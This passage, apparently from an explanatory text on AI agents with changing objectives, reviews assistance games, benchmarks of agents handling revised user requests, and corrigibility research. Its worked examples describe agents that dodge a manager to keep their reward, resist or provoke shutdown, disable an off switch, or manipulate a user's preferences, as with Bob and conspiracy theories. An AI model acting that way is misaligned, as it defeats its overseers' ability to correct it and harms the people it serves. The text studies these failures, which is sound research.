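Estimating how often the manager makes mistakes can make this worse. After ten pushes left and five right, the best explanation that assumes a fixed goal is that the manager wants L and gets one push in three wrong. At that error rate, each further push changes the odds by a factor of only 2, so the robot gives corrections less weight just as the manager is making more of them.

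The robot can avoid this by allowing for changes of mind. Suppose it assumes a 5% chance, before each push, that the manager has switched rooms. Starting from the same ten pushes to the left, its belief changes much faster:

| Pushes to the right | Probability of R if the goal is fixed | Probability of R if the goal may change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1 in 387 million | 35% |
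| 2 | 1 in 43 million | 84% |
| 11 | 90% | 99% |

Two pushes are now enough, but two mistaken ones in a row would also send the robot to the wrong room. How quickly it should forget depends on how often this manager changes plans, which it would also have to learn.

### Helping to build an unknown house

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft. Each block correctly placed or removed gives a reward of 1, and each one wrongly placed or removed gives −1.

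They first tried PPO, the model-free method from the Atari experiments. It easily built houses when it could see the plan, but with the plan hidden it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put a block were wrong and lost it a point. The reward also depended on what the builder did, which made it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped.

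AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its network has AlphaZero's policy and value outputs, plus two more. One predicts the type of block at each place in the finished house, and the other predicts the builder's next action. A tree search uses these predictions to estimate where each action would lead and what reward it would bring. The assistant can therefore dig the foundations, which most plans share, before it knows anything about the roof.

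Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on unfamiliar houses with a simulated builder that imitated people:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

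The last row shows a good assistant that was trained with search but did just as well without it at run time. Its policy takes the whole history of the builder's actions as input, so it can respond to evidence about the goal without planning.

In a study with real people, participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

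However, the plan never changed during an episode. The assistant was correcting its estimate of a fixed goal, so these results don't show what it would do if the person decided halfway through that they wanted higher walls.

### Users who change a request halfway through

Language-model agents receive new instructions as text, so unlike the corridor robot's policy, they have an input for the objective. But the old instructions usually stay in the conversation, and the agent has to work out which still apply.

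*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks, most of which have a simulated customer who changes goals. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. To count as recovering, an agent only had to acknowledge the new goal and not transfer the customer to a person. Claude had the highest overall task score, 69.9% compared with GPT-4o's 59.5%, so noticing a change and dealing with it are different abilities. Many of the changes were also mild, in that the second goal followed the first without contradicting it, as when a customer checks some transactions and then disputes one.

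In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents working on websites to add, correct or withdraw a requirement, usually about 60% of the way through the task. After a correction, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half of the tasks within about 15 further actions. Without the correction, most models completed almost none, so the successes came from using it. Most of the adaptation happened within ten actions, which is much faster than retraining a fixed policy.

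*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test. It turns tasks with answers that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics problems, into conversations in which the user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. Eight models completely solved 58–64% of the tasks when they received the final request in a single message, and 18–26% when they had to piece the same request together from the conversations with the most changes.

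Long conversations could cause such a drop by themselves, so Zhang, Cao and colleagues added a control in which the user followed the first message with many turns that changed nothing. The average score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control, and 0.469 when the same number of turns included real revisions. Most of the loss therefore came from having to recover the request from a changing conversation.

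They then added a program that keeps a list of current requirements and deletes withdrawn ones, along with any conclusions based on them. On conversations of medium difficulty, this raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the agent a perfect list raised it to 0.549, still far below 0.778. The agent could still see the old conversation in that test, so outdated requests may have influenced its answers despite the correct list.

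*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 181 web tasks. Some revisions to the user's request depend on what the agent finds. For example, a user may want a daytime flight but accept an overnight one if flying by day costs over $150 more. The share of tasks completed in full ranged from 28.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 43.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 36.5%.

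These low figures partly reflect how hard the tasks are. For 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tested the agents with every requirement given at the start. Revealing the requirements gradually improved the result in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. They did not run this comparison for requirements that replaced earlier ones, where the conversation experiments suggest that gradual revealing does more harm.

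They also used DeepSeek's model to compare ways of handling a revision. Combining all the instructions into one up-to-date request, while keeping the web pages the agent had already reached, raised the average score from 0.647 to 0.718 and saved about five steps per task. When they also restarted the browser, the score fell to 0.525.

Some work can't be kept or undone, such as a payment for the wrong flight. *Revisable by Design* (2026) tests this problem with revisions that contradict something the agent has already done, and it varies the share of actions that can be reversed.

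### Why a planner might resist a new objective

The agents discussed so far had nothing to gain by keeping the old objective. The corridor robot accepts new rewards because its model covers only ten moves, none of which affects what the manager types.

Suppose the robot's model also covers the manager. Room L still gives a reward of 4 and R gives 2, but the robot at c3 predicts that the manager is about to cut L's reward to 1. If it lets this happen, it will go to R, which is worth 1.62 under its present rewards. If it first makes a two-move detour to avoid the manager, it can still enter L, which is then worth 3.24 × 0.81 = 2.624. The robot therefore takes the detour, and would do so even if it took up to six moves.

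Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that such reasoning would lead almost all sufficiently advanced systems to protect their utility functions from modification, though he also discussed exceptions. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, add that telling the agent its designers meant to give it another objective doesn't help, because the agent still scores the replacement by its current objective. It may also have a reason to convince the designers that nothing needs fixing.

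The ability to predict outcomes makes planners adaptable, but it can also let them avoid a change of objective. A planner with a broad enough model can predict its own reprogramming and act to prevent it, which a policy that always goes left cannot do. This problem arises only if the planner predicts the change, has some way to prevent it, and gives weight to what happens afterwards. A planner that looks five moves ahead in a corridor meets none of these conditions unless someone extends its model.

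An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for accepting the change, but the amount is hard to set. Soares and colleagues study the simplest case, a button that shuts the agent down. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can pay 1 to control whether they do:

| Value of being shut down | Leave the button alone | Pay to prevent a press | Pay to cause a press |
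|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that values shutdown less than continuing to run prevents it, and one that values shutdown more provokes it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. The agent leaves the shutdown button alone only if it values both outcomes equally. But then it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, or to build the same button into other machines it creates. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

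### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the person knows which. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 over acting at once by leaving the switch working.

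Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. The person switches the robot off only when the action would have harmed them, so the robot loses nothing it values by being switched off.

People also make mistakes, however. Let p be the probability that the action is good, and let q be the probability that the person makes the wrong choice. The values are then

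- Acting at once: 10 × (2p − 1)
- Deferring: 10 × (p − q)

When the robot thinks the action is probably good, it should defer only if q is less than 1 − p. In other words, the person must be less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A person who errs 5% of the time is reliable enough for an unsure robot but not for a confident one:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to someone who errs 5% of the time |
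|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

A robot is sometimes right to ignore the person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot with a badly mistaken belief can be just as confident as one with a correct belief. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

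A robot that was as uncertain as possible about what the user wants would be bad at choosing what to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that gave it a stronger reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

The robot's uncertainty may also disappear as it learns. The game assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could get the same information another way, it might disable the switch, get the information, and then decide for itself.

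Soares and colleagues object that uncertainty doesn't protect against mistakes in how the agent learns. They imagine an agent that is certain it should maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

One reply is that a robot that has really learned what people want does little harm when it stops deferring. The disagreement is then about whether designers can write a learning rule that reliably produces such a robot. The robot that assumed a fixed goal shows how a small error in the rule can matter. After ten pushes to the left, it puts its chance of being wrong about L at less than one in 3 billion, and the manager's chance of being wrong at one in ten. It would therefore ignore the switch when the manager had changed plans. The robot that allows for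 changes of mind always puts its own chance of being wrong at 5% or more before the next push, so in a choice like this one it would always defer to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

### Objectives that the agent can influence

An agent that serves the person's current wishes has no old objective to protect, but it may be able to change those wishes. Suppose the robot at c1 earns 4 for delivering to whichever room the manager wants when it arrives, and the manager wants R. Delivering to R takes five moves and is worth 2.624. If the robot can instead spend one step persuading the manager to prefer L, it can then deliver next door, which is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The robot therefore does better by persuading the manager to want the easier delivery, and the manager still ends up satisfied.

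*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cases where what a person wants can change. The reward parameter θ can change at every step, and the transition probabilities describe how the agent's actions affect it. The person can therefore reward the same event differently before and after a change.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The first one the agent shows him scores −100 by his original preferences and changes those preferences, so each later one scores +100. If the agent maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur, three steps give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so with a horizon of three or more it makes him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained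 on long-term engagement have this kind of objective.

A short horizon removes some of these incentives but not all. For example, clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust the system less later, so an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it.

The designer could instead choose a different version of the person to judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities and find a weakness in each:

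| Whose wishes count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| The person at the start | Can hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| The person as they would have developed without the agent | Gives no credit for helping them to develop further |
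| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the agent able to do very little |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| One version that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which version that is |
| Every version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

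An agent that acts only on the user's initial wishes can leave the user unhappy, though this approach can seem safest because it gives the agent no direct reward for changing those wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life if he had it. An agent acting on his first wish would make him a poet and then keep him one, however unhappy he became.

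The language-model tests all score agents against the user's latest request, which is hardly controversial when someone is booking a flight. The right standard is less clear when Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then tells it some time later to forget that and order fast food. She made the first request to guard against this moment, but it is her life, and she may have good reasons for changing her mind. Judging the assistant by which choice she is later glad of would favour her most experienced self, but it would also reward an assistant that talked her out of worrying about her health.

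More information about Alice would not necessarily settle this. Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows every version of the person's preferences and how its actions would change them, and the disagreement remains. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe welcome and unwelcome influence. A model of a music teacher whose pupil hates practising now but will love playing later could have the same rewards and transition probabilities as a model of the agent that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. To treat the two cases differently, a designer has to go beyond those numbers and judge which ways of changing someone's mind are acceptable.
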